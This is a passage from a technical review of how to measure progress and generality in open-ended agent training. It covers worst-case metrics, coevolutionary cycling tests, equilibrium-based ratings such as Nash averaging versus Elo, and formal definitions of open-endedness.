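Here P is the distribution from which the tester drew the levels, p_θ(π) is the policy's success rate on level θ, and Q is any other level distribution that obeys the limit. At α = 0.01, no level may be more than 100 times as common under Q as under P. Apart from estimation error, a policy with a CVaR of 0.8 at 1 per cent will succeed at least 80 per cent of the time in any deployment whose level distribution obeys this limit. This guarantee is useful to a developer who knows the deployment frequencies roughly. It does not cover levels that the generator never produces, because their probability is zero under P and must therefore be zero under Q.

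Suppose a self-driving car crashes on every icy road and on no others. If the generator puts ice on 1 road in 100, the CVaR at 1 per cent is zero. If it puts ice on 1 road in 1,000, only a tenth of the worst 1 per cent of roads are icy, and the CVaR rises to 0.9. If it puts ice on 1 road in 100,000, a sample of 10,000 roads will contain no ice about 90 per cent of the time, so the car will usually get a perfect score. To find failures that rare, a tester needs to search for them directly.

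## Measuring progress when tasks and opponents change

CVaR and capability envelopes describe a finished policy. To tell whether an agent is improving, a developer has to compare scores from different times, but in open-ended training the tasks or opponents have usually changed in between.

### What a rising or flat score can mean

Suppose an agent solves 90 per cent of easy levels and 30 per cent of hard ones. If a generator produces equal numbers of both, the agent's overall success rate is 60 per cent. If the generator drifts until nine levels in ten are easy, that rate rises to 84 per cent, although the agent has learned nothing. Now suppose the agent improves to 95 per cent on easy levels and 50 per cent on hard ones, while the generator moves to nine hard levels in ten. The overall success rate still falls to 54.5 per cent.

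A tester who knows which levels are hard can report results on easy and hard levels separately. This is more difficult with opponents, because the only way to find out how strong an opponent is is to play against it. *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (2019) sets out two possible explanations for a simulated predator catching half its prey both early and late in training. Either neither side has improved, or both have and their improvements have cancelled out.

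Researchers call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay where she is. The biologist Leigh Van Valen borrowed the name in 1973 to explain why the species in any one group seemed to go extinct at a constant rate. He argued that as a species adapts, its competitors, predators and prey adapt too, which keeps later species from becoming safer.

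Scores can also level off because the scorer can no longer tell good work from better work. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaRL*, studied tasks such as travel planning, which have no single right answer, so a language model judges each attempt on a numerical scale. As the agent improved, the scores for its attempts at a task bunched together, for example between 0.8 and 0.9 out of 1. Repeated scores for the same attempt varied about as much as scores for different attempts. The researchers therefore had the judge compare attempts in pairs, in both orders, and ranked them by the results. They did this to train the agent, but a tester could compare new attempts with archived ones in the same way. Such comparisons can reveal an improvement that the scores don't show, but they can't establish that either attempt is good enough to use.

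### Going round in circles

Competing populations can also change constantly without improving. Suppose a training process for rock-paper-scissors keeps replacing its champion with a player that beats it. If the first champion always plays rock, the second will play paper, the third scissors and the fourth rock again. Each new champion wins every game against its predecessor, so a chart of those results would show only wins.

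When tested against all the earlier champions, the fourth beats the third, loses to the second and draws with the first. Counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, it averages 0.5. The fifth and sixth champions will also average 0.5, each against the three before it. A player who chooses each move with probability one third averages 0.5 against any of these champions too, but no opponent can exploit that strategy. The process never settles on it because the strategy never beats the current champion more than half the time.

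In *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, Cartlidge and Bullock (2004) evolved two populations of 20 simulated players for 256 generations. Each player's genes were three numbers that set how often it chose rock, paper and scissors. In every generation, each player met every member of the other population, and high scorers were more likely to reproduce. Once one population came to favour rock, the other soon evolved to favour paper, and in the run they describe in detail, a full cycle took about 40 generations. Selection favoured whoever did best against the current opponents in each generation, but the players at the end were no better than their ancestors.

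### Testing against earlier opponents

In a simulation, researchers can save copies of earlier agents and test a modern predator against its prey's distant ancestors, which is impossible in nature. Cliff and Miller, who were evolving simulated pursuers and evaders, proposed such a test in 1995 and called it "current individual versus ancestral opponent", or CIAO. After training, the tester runs the best individual from each generation against the best opponent from that generation and from every earlier one. A run of 256 generations requires 32,896 pairings. The tester plots the results in a grid, with one shaded cell per pairing.

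Cliff and Miller also predicted what the grids would look like. With steady progress, an individual beats older ancestral opponents by wider margins, so the shading changes smoothly across the grid. With regular cycling, an individual beats recent opponents, loses to somewhat older ones and beats still older ones, which produces diagonal bands.

Real grids are seldom this clear. Of 22 that Cartlidge and Bullock found in published work, eight showed smooth progress, four showed no progress and ten had an irregular patchwork of lines and rectangles, which they call tartan. None had regular bands. Cartlidge and Bullock showed that irregular cycling and random drift in strategies can both produce the tartan pattern, which some researchers had taken as evidence of cycling. Each rectangle is a period in which neither side's champion changed, and its shade depends only on which two strategies met.

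To tell the two apart, the tester needs a record of what the champions did as well as whether they won. Cartlidge and Bullock marked every generation in which the best player in one population chose paper, or the best player in the other chose rock, more than 66 per cent of the time. A regularly repeating sequence of marks is good evidence of a cycle. This was easy in a game with three moves, but for a driving policy the tester would first have to decide which behaviours to log.

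An agent that beats all its old opponents may still have learned only a narrow skill. If every opponent in a run shares a weakness, the agent can improve for thousands of generations by exploiting it. *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* therefore separates historical progress, which is improvement against earlier opponents, from global progress, which is improvement against both earlier and later ones. To measure global progress, Nolfi and Floreano introduced the "master tournament" in 1998, in which each generation's best individual plays the best opponents of all generations. For 256 generations, this takes 65,536 pairings, about twice as many as playing only earlier opponents. Because all these opponents come from one run, they may still share a weakness. Opponents from separate runs, which Miconi used in 2009, are less likely to share one, so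 a tester can learn more from them.

Agents can also train against the opponents saved in the archive. *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* (2015) reports that Nolfi and Floreano found that keeping ancestors as opponents reduced cycling, but also made success against ancestors increasingly important relative to success against the current generation. After 1,000 generations, an agent that meets every saved opponent equally often plays the newest one in about one game in 1,000. Because the agent has trained on the archive, the archive can also no longer serve as an independent test.

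A fixed reference avoids some of these difficulties. The same review describes work by Noble and Watson (2001), who evolved poker players and added some fixed, hand-written strategies. Scores against such strategies can be compared across generations, but they no longer show improvement once the players win so reliably that the scores stop changing.

### COvolve's equilibrium mixture

COvolve, which uses a language model to write both policies and environments, makes archive testing part of training. It records the success rate of policy i in environment j as entry mᵢⱼ of a payoff matrix M, which has a row for each stored policy and a column for each stored environment. Because the stored programs never change, entries from the first and last rounds are comparable.

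Sygkounas and colleagues adapted this procedure from policy-space response oracles, a method that trains game players against growing sets of opponents. They treat the matrix as a game between a player who chooses policies and a player who chooses environments. The first player's best strategy is the set of probabilities p* that makes the lowest average success rate as high as possible:

p* = argmax_p minⱼ Σᵢ pᵢ · mᵢⱼ.

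At the start of each episode, the program draws one policy according to these probabilities and uses it throughout. The calculation is a standard linear programming problem, and a small example can be solved by hand. Suppose policy 1 is older and policy 2 is the newest.

| Strategy | Success in environment 1 | Success in environment 2 | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 only | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
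| Policy 2 only | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Each policy half the time | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Policy 1 in 38 per cent of episodes | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The last row is the equilibrium. Any other mixture does worse in one of the two environments. The newest policy has a slightly higher mean (0.65) but a much lower worst-case score. A controller that could recognise the environment and pick the right policy would score 1.00 and 0.90, far better than any of these options. COvolve's mixture does not match policies to environments, but it preserves old skills by keeping the old policies in use, so no single policy has to learn everything.

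Sygkounas and colleagues checked whether the weights matter by testing a mixture that gives every stored policy the same probability. On the three standard MiniGrid tests where the equilibrium mixture scored 1.00, the equal mixture scored 0.86, 0.62 and 0.66. In the unfamiliar driving town it scored 0.13, against 0.71 for the equilibrium mixture. Keeping old policies is not enough if the program uses the bad ones as often as the good ones. They also repeated the main experiment, in a single run, with an older language model, GPT-4.1, in place of GPT-5.2. The environments were simpler and the policies weaker, but the equilibrium mixture still did better on the archive than the newest policy alone.

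The mixture's lowest success rate can mislead as a measure of progress in the same way as fitness. Adding an environment to the matrix can lower this rate, adding a policy can raise it, and either can leave it unchanged. If it stays flat, the policies may be improving as the environments get harder, or both may have stalled. An impossible environment would hold the rate at zero, which is one reason COvolve restricts its generator to feasible layouts. The rows and columns of the matrix are more informative, because a tester can compare successive policies on one fixed environment.

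The equilibrium also covers only the environments already in the archive. The next environment added is the candidate on which the mixture performs worst, so its minimum performance in the previous round poorly predicts its performance on the new environment.

### POET and the count of solved environments

In 2019 Wang, Lehman, Clune and Stanley introduced POET, the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, which evolves terrain together with simulated walkers. It begins with one easy environment and one agent, and trains each agent in its own environment. Periodically it makes altered copies of the environments, with wider gaps or higher stumps, for example. It discards copies that are too easy or too hard for the existing agents, and of the rest it gives priority to those that differ most from earlier environments. It also tests agents in one another's environments and transfers an agent if it does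 better there than the agent already there. Transfers help because the skills needed for one terrain sometimes develop on a very different one.

A POET run therefore ends with a collection of specialists. No single agent has to cope with all the terrains, so an average success rate has little meaning. Wang and colleagues later proposed a different measure, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved (ANNECS). A new environment adds one to the count if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the agents produced so far when POET creates it, and if some agent later solves it. The first condition excludes trivial variations and the second excludes impossible ones. The count keeps climbing as long as the system finds problems it can't yet solve and then solves them, so if it levels off, that process has probably stalled.

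Jiang and colleagues argue in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* that such a count can rise forever without the agent becoming more capable in general. They imagine a process that ends up producing only mazes. If the agent struggles with each new variation before solving it, every maze adds to the count. After 10,000 mazes, the agent may be very good at mazes and unable to do anything else. Measures of novelty alone have the same problem, since a process could score highly by continually enlarging its mazes and the agent's memory.

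Despite this objection, the count is a reasonable test of whether a process has stalled, which was the main worry about early open-ended systems. It is much weaker evidence about how broadly the system has learned. Because the count never goes down, it also can't show when agents have lost the ability to solve environments from early in the run. The archive tests used for COvolve can detect this loss.

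Jiang and colleagues suggest tracking the variety of solved tasks by criteria chosen for each domain, but they accept that this will not work everywhere. They think a general measure might combine the novelty of the tasks with what the agent does in them, but they do not propose a formula. They define model A as more general than model B if, for a given set of tasks and a pass mark, A passes more tasks and does at least as well as B on every task that B passes. Many pairs of models cannot be ranked under this definition, and DeepMind's researchers had the same problem with XLand.

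### Normalised percentiles in XLand

An XLand task consists of a three-dimensional world, a game and the policies that control the other players. The game gives each player a goal, such as holding a purple sphere while an opponent is out of sight. A player receives a reward of 1 for each of the episode's 900 time steps in which its goal is satisfied. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, explain why neither the average nor the worst-case return measures performance well across these tasks. The best possible return may be hundreds of points in one game and a handful in another, so an average mostly reflects the games with high possible returns. Even if the returns were rescaled, an average could hide rare failures, and one impossible task would hold the worst case at zero.

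Their alternative begins with an agent's performance on one goal. For agent π and goal g, they take its expected return over the worlds, against whichever known co-players and co-player goals make that return lowest. Call this perf(π, g). The best value that any mixture of the known agents achieves is norm(g), which serves as an estimate of the highest obtainable score. The normalised score is

s(π, g) = perf(π, g) / norm(g).

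A score of 0.5 means the agent gets half of what the best known mixture gets on the same goal. Evaluators then sort the agent's scores over all the games and record every whole percentile from 0 to 50, which gives 51 numbers. The 0th percentile is the agent's score on its worst game, and the 50th is its median score. If the first number above zero is at the 10th percentile, the agent scores above zero on at least 90 per cent of the games.

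Stooke and colleagues call one agent better than another only if its scores are at least as high at all 51 percentiles from the 0th to the 50th, and strictly higher at one or more. They stop at the median so that an agent can't make up for failing most games by excelling at the rest. An expert on 40 per cent of the games that scores nothing on the others has a zero at every one of these percentiles, so it ranks below a mediocre agent that scores a little on every game.

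Suppose two agents play five games, with the following normalised scores.

| Agent | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 | Game 4 | Game 5 | Mean | Median | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A has the higher mean and median, but B has the higher minimum, so neither agent is better than the other by this rule. The result is the same under Jiang and colleagues' definition with a pass mark of 0.4, because B passes all five games and A only four, but B does worse than A on the four that A passes. This seems right to me only if we have no further information, which a developer usually has. For example, if game three represents stopping for pedestrians, B is the obvious choice.

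Suppose that a new agent doubles the best known result on game three. B's score there falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and its mean falls to 0.47, although B has not changed. If the developer then trains B to raise its raw return on game three by 40 per cent, its normalised score there will be 0.35. A chart that compares this with the original 0.5 would show a decline.

As with regret, a higher best known result can undo a ranking even when neither agent has changed. Suppose agent C scores 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 on three games and agent D scores 0.7, 0.5 and 0.9. Both have a minimum of 0.5 and C has the higher median, so C is better. If the best known result on the first game doubles, C's score there falls to 0.25 and D's to 0.35. D now has the higher minimum while C still has the higher median, so C is no longer better.

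Stooke and colleagues accept a moving reference because nobody knows the optimal policy for each game. They treat finding stronger agents and improving the evaluation as the same problem. A developer can still compare agents fairly over time by saving the old agents and the raw returns, then recalculating every score with the newest reference. The old agents may also need to play again, because a new co-player can be a tougher opponent than any in the earlier population and so lower their perf as well.

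### XLand's held-out tasks

Percentiles describe performance on a chosen set of games. XLand is far too large to test in full, and Stooke and colleagues worried that a few thousand arbitrarily drawn tasks would miss much of its variety, so they designed the evaluation set to cover particular features evenly. They took worlds from different stages of an earlier training process, which gave a range from simple to complicated, and added others with rare features such as narrow doorways. The games had two or three players and were spread evenly over levels of competitiveness and balance (roughly, how far the rules favour one side). Seven stored policies served as co-players, including one that never moves and one that acts at random.

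The test set combined 1,678 pairs of a world and a game with all seven co-players, giving 11,746 tasks. A separate validation set had 2,900 pairs, and its games and worlds had to differ from those in the test set by a minimum distance. Training used the validation percentiles to adjust its stream of tasks, so the final test needed a separate set, as in the work of Li and colleagues.

Stooke and colleagues also wrote 42 tasks by hand and kept them out of training. Some are familiar games, such as hide and seek, capture the flag and king of the hill. Others test a single skill, such as "Stop Rolling", in which the agent must keep a sphere from rolling down a slope onto a red floor. Many of the 42 tasks would almost never appear in a sample from the generated tasks. They are also much easier to interpret, because a reader can see what an agent that fails "Stop Rolling" cannot do.

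The final agent earned some reward on every evaluation task that humans could solve. It had never practised those tasks, so this was strong evidence that training on a changing stream of games had produced broad competence. However, an agent can earn some reward by satisfying a goal for just a few of the 900 steps, so the higher percentiles are needed to show whether it played well.

Stooke and colleagues acknowledge that the percentiles still depend on how the tasks were distributed. Suppose the set in the five-game example contained game three five times. A would then have five zeros out of nine scores, so its median and every lower percentile would be 0, while B would have 0.5 at all of them. B would now be the better agent by the official rule, only because one game appears more often.

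### How copies of a task change a ranking

Accidental repetition of this kind is common in tests that nobody designed as a sample. On Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing language models, users type any request they like and choose between the answers of two models. The site converts these choices into ratings based on Elo, a system devised for chess. The difference between two Elo ratings predicts how often one competitor will beat the other:

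P(X beats Y) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_Y − R_X)/400)).

Testing agents on new requests from users covers a very wide range of subjects, and developers can't easily train on those requests in advance. But if users keep sending variations of the same request, that request counts many times in the results.

Suppose three models attempt two tasks, and then somebody adds three copies of task 2.

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Mean, one copy of task 2 | Mean, four copies of task 2 | Nash average |
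|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Y | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Z | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The copies move model X from first place to last. Elo ratings change just as much. If the model with the higher score wins each comparison, then without the copies X and Y win one task each, so their ratings are equal. With the copies, Y wins four of the five comparisons, which corresponds to a lead of 241 Elo points.

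*Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) simulated what happens when developers aim for a high Elo rating on such a test. Each simulated model had a level of competence in each of several skills, and each prompt required some mixture of them. In every round, a new model joined only if it would take first place. Over 32 trials, the models became steadily more specialised under Elo. The quickest way to climb the ranking was to improve the skill that the average prompt needed most, so a slight excess of one skill in the initial prompts influenced all the later rounds. Adding prompts that best separated the existing models, a common way to build benchmarks, made the specialisation worse. The simulation leaves out every other reason that developers have for improving a model, so it shows that Elo pushes them towards specialisation but not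 how strongly.

### Nash averaging

In 2018 Balduzzi and colleagues proposed a way to keep duplicate agents or tasks from affecting ratings. They treat evaluation as a game in which one player picks an agent and the other picks a task. The first player receives the agent's score on the task and the second loses the same amount, so the second looks for tasks on which the agents do badly. An agent's Nash average is its mean score across the tasks, weighted by how often the second player picks each task at the Nash equilibrium.

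In the example above, let q be the weight on task 1. Model X averages 0.3 + 0.6q and model Y averages 0.6 − 0.1q. The second player minimizes the higher average by making the two equal, which gives q = 3/7. Both models then average 0.56, and model Z averages 0.50. If three copies of task 2 are added, the four versions share its weight of 4/7 and every rating stays the same. If there are several equilibria, Balduzzi and colleagues choose the one that spreads the weights most evenly.

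This is the same calculation COvolve uses, with models in place of policies and tasks in place of environments, and it has the same weakness. If one task is impossible, the second player puts all the weight on it and every agent gets a rating of zero. Ties are also common, because all the agents in use at equilibrium have the same rating. In the example, X and Y tie even though they are good at quite different things. The scores for the separate tasks show those differences.

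### A game with three players

Chatbot Arena compares two models on one prompt, so Liu and colleagues describe it as a game with three players. Two of them, the king and the rebel, each choose a model, and the third chooses the prompt. The king receives 1 if its model gives a much better answer than the rebel's and −1 if it gives a much worse one. Smaller differences earn half as much, and a tie earns 0. The rebel receives the opposite amount, except that it always receives −1 if it chooses the same model as the king. This exception prevents both from settling on the same model. The prompt player receives the size of the difference, whichever model wins, so it looks for prompts that separate the two models.

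A model's rating is the change in the king's average payoff if the king switches to that model while the other two players keep their equilibrium strategies:

rating(a) = u(a, x_others) − u(x),

where u is the king's average payoff and x stands for the strategies of all three players. Since nobody can gain by switching at an equilibrium, the highest possible rating is zero. A model that would cost the king 0.2 per comparison has a rating of −0.2.

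Games like this, with three players and payoffs that no longer add up to zero, can have many equilibria that lead to different ratings. On their real data, Liu and colleagues found 80 equilibria in which no player randomises and computed another 128 in which players do, each with a different set of ratings. The old rule of choosing the most even equilibrium also stops working, because duplicate options change the weights. If a player has two options, A and B, and B is listed three times, an even spread over the four entries gives A a quarter of the weight, while an even spread over the distinct options would give it half.

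Their solution is a new measure of evenness, affinity entropy, which counts options as copies if they lead to the same payoffs whatever the other players do. The computation starts from the most even strategy by this measure, with all three players choosing almost regardless of payoff, and gradually makes them more sensitive to payoffs until each is playing close to its best response. The ratings use the equilibrium reached at the end. Of the 128 randomised equilibria they computed, this was the least risky for players who could not be sure that the others would aim for the same one.

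The main experiment used 500 prompts from a public benchmark and the answers of 17 language models. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged each pair of answers eight times, four times in each order, for a total of 544,000 judgements. The equilibrium ranking was close to the Elo ranking, with a few models moving by a place or two. Liu and colleagues then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. After 250 copies, its Elo rank had dropped a long way, but it stayed first in the equilibrium ranking even after 500. When the copies differed slightly from the originals, the exact guarantee no longer applied, but the equilibrium ranking changed only gradually.

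In the simulation, models competing for a high equilibrium rating kept a wide range of skills. Once the leading models had improved at one skill, prompts about it no longer separated those models, so the equilibrium weight shifted to prompts about other skills.

The ranking of the 17 models is not very reliable, because Gemini 1.5 Pro was the judge and also came first, and Liu and colleagues warn that a model may prefer its own answers. The experiment is still good evidence that copies do not affect the method, because the same judge marked everything. The method can handle tens of thousands of prompts and tens of models on ordinary hardware, but it needs a judgement for every pair of models on every prompt, whereas Elo can work with whatever comparisons users make. The ratings also depend heavily on a few prompts that separate the strongest models, so a mistaken judgement on one of those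 affects the ratings much more than it would affect an average.

Whether an evaluator should remove the effect of copies depends on why they exist. If thousands of people ask a model for help with the same tax form, the repetition shows what users need, and a company that wants to satisfy most of them should count every request. Voting theorists treat votes the same way, because a method that ignored identical votes would defeat the purpose of an election. If the copies come from a flawed generator or from somebody trying to lower a rival's rating, the evaluator should remove their influence.

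The prompt player's reward causes a more serious problem for safety testing. A prompt that draws an equally dangerous answer from every model does not distinguish between them, so it earns no reward and tends to get little or no weight at equilibrium. The best-rated model may still give that answer, and a developer will only find out by checking its answers against a fixed standard of safety.

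## Judging whether new tasks are still novel and learnable

A task generator can start repeating itself long before a run ends. Later test results then measure how well agents handle variations on old tasks, even if the scores are sound. ANNECS, the count of solved environments, detects this repetition only through what the agents solve. An evaluator can also examine the tasks directly to check whether the latest ones are still new and whether any agent can still learn from them.

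### A definition based on prediction

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines open-endedness through an observer who tries to predict a system's output. The system produces a sequence of artefacts X₁, X₂, …, such as levels, written tasks or saved copies of an agent. After seeing the first t artefacts, the observer predicts a later one, X_T, and the loss ℓ(t, T) measures how wrong the prediction is. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions.

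Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

Learnability: for every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

The first condition means that an observer who stops learning at any point will later meet something even harder to predict. The second means that seeing more of the past always improves the observer's prediction of a given future artefact. Learnability in this sense is a property of a whole stream of artefacts, unlike the learnability score p(1−p), which describes one agent's success on one level.

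Three simple streams illustrate the conditions. Suppose the loss is measured in bits, roughly the number of yes-or-no questions the observer would still need to ask. In the first stream, every artefact is a string of eight fair coin tosses. The second repeats the same three mazes in order. The third is a growing collection of puzzles with their solutions, each of which introduces one technique and uses all the earlier ones. If each unfamiliar technique adds one bit to the loss, then ℓ(t, T) = T − t.

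| Stream | Artefacts seen | Loss on 20th | Loss on 30th | Loss on 40th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 10 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Random noise | 15 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Repeating mazes | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeating mazes | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Solved puzzles | 10 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Solved puzzles | 15 | 5 | 15 | 25 |

Novelty makes the loss rise from left to right, and learnability makes it fall as the observer sees more artefacts. Only the puzzles show both patterns. An observer who did not know the coin was fair would improve for a while, but the strings would still not be novel, because the observer's loss would be the same for every future string. The mazes would fail the novelty test even with an observer who had seen only one of them, because one of the three must be the hardest to predict and no later maze can be harder.

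Hughes and colleagues also consider a television that someone keeps switching to arbitrary new channels. Earlier channels don't help the viewer predict the next one, so the stream is novel but not learnable. The puzzles would fail in the same way if each one needed tricks unrelated to the others.

Real streams will rarely meet the learnability condition exactly. If puzzle 20 did not use the technique from puzzle 12, studying puzzle 12 would not help with puzzle 20, and that one exception would violate the condition. Hughes and colleagues therefore suggest a weaker version, in which a longer history only has to help with high probability.

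The novelty condition, by contrast, is easy to meet in trivial ways. Losses that rise from 10 to 10.5 to 10.75 and so on, never reaching 11, would satisfy it. So could increasingly long strings of tosses from one biased coin, because the total loss rises with the length of the string. An observer who starts out unsure of the bias also predicts better, on average, after seeing more tosses. Measuring the loss per toss instead of the total removes the rise. The evaluator has to choose the loss before seeing the system's output, since otherwise they could pick one that gives the verdict they want.

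### The observer and the time span

The same stream can be open-ended for one observer and not for another. During training, AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, kept finding strong moves that human professionals would rarely have played. Experts who studied its games won more often against it, so for them its successive versions were both novel and learnable. An oracle that knew perfect play would find nothing new in them. An average player would be surprised earlier in training but would eventually stop learning from the games.

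Learnability also depends on how much the observer can remember. If an observer of the puzzle stream can remember only 20 techniques, its loss on puzzle 100 is 80 bits whether it has seen 40 puzzles or 60. The extra 20 puzzles don't reduce its loss, so the same puzzles are no longer learnable for this observer.

Whether an observer judges a system to be open-ended can also depend on how long they watch it. AdA, a later DeepMind agent, trained on a successor to XLand that had 25 billion possible tasks. Hughes and colleagues judge that its new abilities began to level off after about a month of training, because both the task space and the agent's network were limited. An observer would therefore have called the process open-ended after a week but not after a year.

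*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) adopts this definition but notes that it makes the judgement subjective. Hughes and colleagues reply that anyone can test the claim once the evaluator has fixed the observer. This answer is fair if the evaluator names both the observer and the time span, because the description "open-ended" is not testable without them.

It also follows that a task-writing language model trained on a fixed dataset is not open-ended for any observer who can learn to predict that dataset. Hughes and colleagues accept that this argument weakens when the model's input keeps changing. In Automated Capability Discovery, for example, the scientist model sees archived tasks in each round.

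### How much an agent must know to do better

An agent can get better at predicting a stream without getting better at any task. In *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, Zhu and Van Roy (2026) therefore ask how much an agent must know about its environment to reach a given level of reward.

They study bandit problems, named after slot machines, in which an agent repeatedly picks an action and receives a noisy reward, and its actions never change the environment. Write ω for the unknown facts about the environment and r(A) for the average reward of action A. The "bit-equivalent" of an expected reward ρ is

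B_ρ = inf I(ω; A), over all ways of choosing A such that E[r(A)] ≥ ρ.

Here inf means the lowest value the quantity can reach or approach, and I(ω; A) is the mutual information, which measures how much the choice of action depends on facts about the environment. Suppose one of eight machines pays 1, the rest pay nothing, and each is equally likely to be the one that pays. Choosing at random earns 1/8 on average and requires no information. Earning 1 every time requires knowing which machine pays, which takes 3 bits.

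To test whether an environment is open-ended, Zhu and Van Roy take the bit-equivalent of an agent's expected reward at each step and average it over the first T steps. The environment qualifies if, for some agent, this average grows at least in proportion to T.

Ordinary bandit problems fail the test. With eight machines, the bit-equivalent cannot exceed 3 bits, however long the agent plays. Problems with infinitely many machines also fail if the payoffs are independent draws from one distribution, because after T steps the agent has tried at most T machines, and identifying one of them takes at most log T bits. Problems with a fixed number of unknown quantities and Gaussian noise fail because the agent's total information also grows only logarithmically.

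Gathering a lot of information doesn't help if the agent can't use it. If an agent is choosing among eight slot machines, and each machine's payoff is a noiseless random real number, one pull reveals that machine's payoff to unlimited precision, which is technically an infinite amount of information. Only 3 bits of it could affect the agent's choice, because 3 bits are enough to specify one of eight machines.

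Their open-ended example, the "insatiable linear bandit", amounts to an endless row of switches. Each switch has a hidden value drawn from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 1. The agent turns on any finite number of switches and receives the sum of their values, plus noise. Turning on an unfamiliar switch lowers the reward by 1 on average, but about 16 per cent of switches have positive values. An agent that knew the values of the first m switches would turn on only the positive ones and earn about 0.083m on average, so it can always earn more by learning about more switches.

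An agent that considers only the first 100 switches will eventually stop improving. Thompson sampling, a standard method in which the agent acts on a random guess drawn from its current beliefs, fails because it considers too many. Under any such guess, infinitely many untested switches look good, and turning on more and more of them drives the expected reward towards minus infinity. Zhu and Van Roy prove that a version of the method achieves the required linear growth if it limits the number of switches it considers and raises that limit at a suitable rate.

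An environment can be open-ended even with bounded rewards, as in a variant where each action either succeeds or fails. The success rate can flatten out near 100 per cent while each tiny improvement still requires a lot of new knowledge, so a flat success curve is weak evidence that an agent has nothing left to learn.

These results cover only bandits. In mazes, robotics and web browsing, an agent's actions change what happens next, and Zhu and Van Roy leave such environments to future work. The bit-equivalent also depends on a probability distribution over possible environments, which evaluators of generated tasks rarely have.

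### Measures from artificial life

Researchers in artificial life, who build simulated populations that evolve, have been measuring continued change since the 1990s. One of their main problems is that most mutants die out quickly, so counting them all would make almost any population seem to produce a lot of novelty. The encyclopedia article *Open-Ended Evolution* (2022) describes two remedies. Persistence filtering counts an organism only if it still has living descendants a set number of generations later. A shadow run repeats the simulation without natural selection to show how much apparent novelty chance alone produces.

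Both methods would suit generated levels. With ACCEL, for example, a tester could count an edited level as new only if its descendants were still in the store 50 rounds later. The tester could also run a second copy, the shadow run, that kept edited levels at random instead of by estimated regret. If 300 lineages survived in the main run and 280 in the shadow run, selection for regret would explain very little of the novelty.

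The best-known measures are the evolutionary activity statistics that Bedau, Snyder and Packard proposed in 1998. *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) describes three of them. Diversity is the number of traits present at a given time, new activity is the rate at which lasting new traits appear, and mean cumulative activity is the number of traits seen so far divided by current diversity. Evolution counts as unbounded if new activity stays positive and at least one of the other two grows without limit.

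According to *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics*, the fossil record of multicellular life met this standard, but the early simulations Echo and Tierra did not. Channon reported in 2001 that a simulation called Geb also met it. A later set of measures, MODES, tracks change, novelty, diversity and complexity.

These statistics require no learning observer, but someone still has to decide what counts as a trait. If every arrangement of walls is a trait, the five-by-five maze has about five billion traits. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) adopts a stricter rule, which treats new instances of an existing model as variation and counts only changes to the model, or to the language that describes it, towards open-endedness. Under this rule, a new arrangement of walls would not count, but a locked door would if no setting of θ could have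 produced it. *A Matter of Time* (2026) recommends a related test, which checks whether novelty keeps exceeding what a fixed, finite description can generate. It recommends using this test only alongside other measures, because the test shows only that novelty persists.

*On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (2024) acknowledges that the field has no agreed standard measure of open-endedness. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) reports Stepney and Hickinbotham's argument that researchers should study the mechanisms behind open-endedness, not just try to quantify it. Hughes and colleagues, by contrast, think measurement is both possible and important. Evaluators have good reason to measure open-endedness and study its mechanisms, because a mechanism sometimes shows that a stream of new tasks must end. For example, POET generates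 terrains from a fixed set of parameters, so it will run out of challenges once its agents can solve every terrain those parameters allow.

### No finite run can confirm an endless process

In *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (2023), Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues call a process open-ended for an observer if, at any time, it will later produce something the observer considers new. Checking this directly would mean waiting forever, so they suggest instead plotting the number of new goals an agent has found or mastered and extrapolating. By this test, the agent is open-ended if the curve keeps growing, even logarithmically, but not if it levels off.

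Extrapolation is least reliable for slow growth. Suppose two generators have each produced 1,000 tasks. From then on, the first finds 50 new kinds of task every time its total output doubles, which is logarithmic growth. The second finds 50 in the next doubling and 4 per cent fewer in each one after that. By the 16,000th task, four doublings later, the first has found 200 more kinds and the second about 188. If discoveries arrive at random, a count of 200 typically varies by about 14 from run to run, so the tester can't tell the two generators apart. Yet the second will never find more than 1,250 further kinds, while the first has no limit.

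The two definitions also disagree about slow growth. Sigaud and colleagues accept a logarithmic rate of new goals, whereas Zhu and Van Roy require the average bit-equivalent to grow linearly. *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) notes that most artificial evolutionary systems have reached a plateau in complexity, so an evaluator who sees growth slowing should probably expect it to level off.

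### Novelty without growing ability

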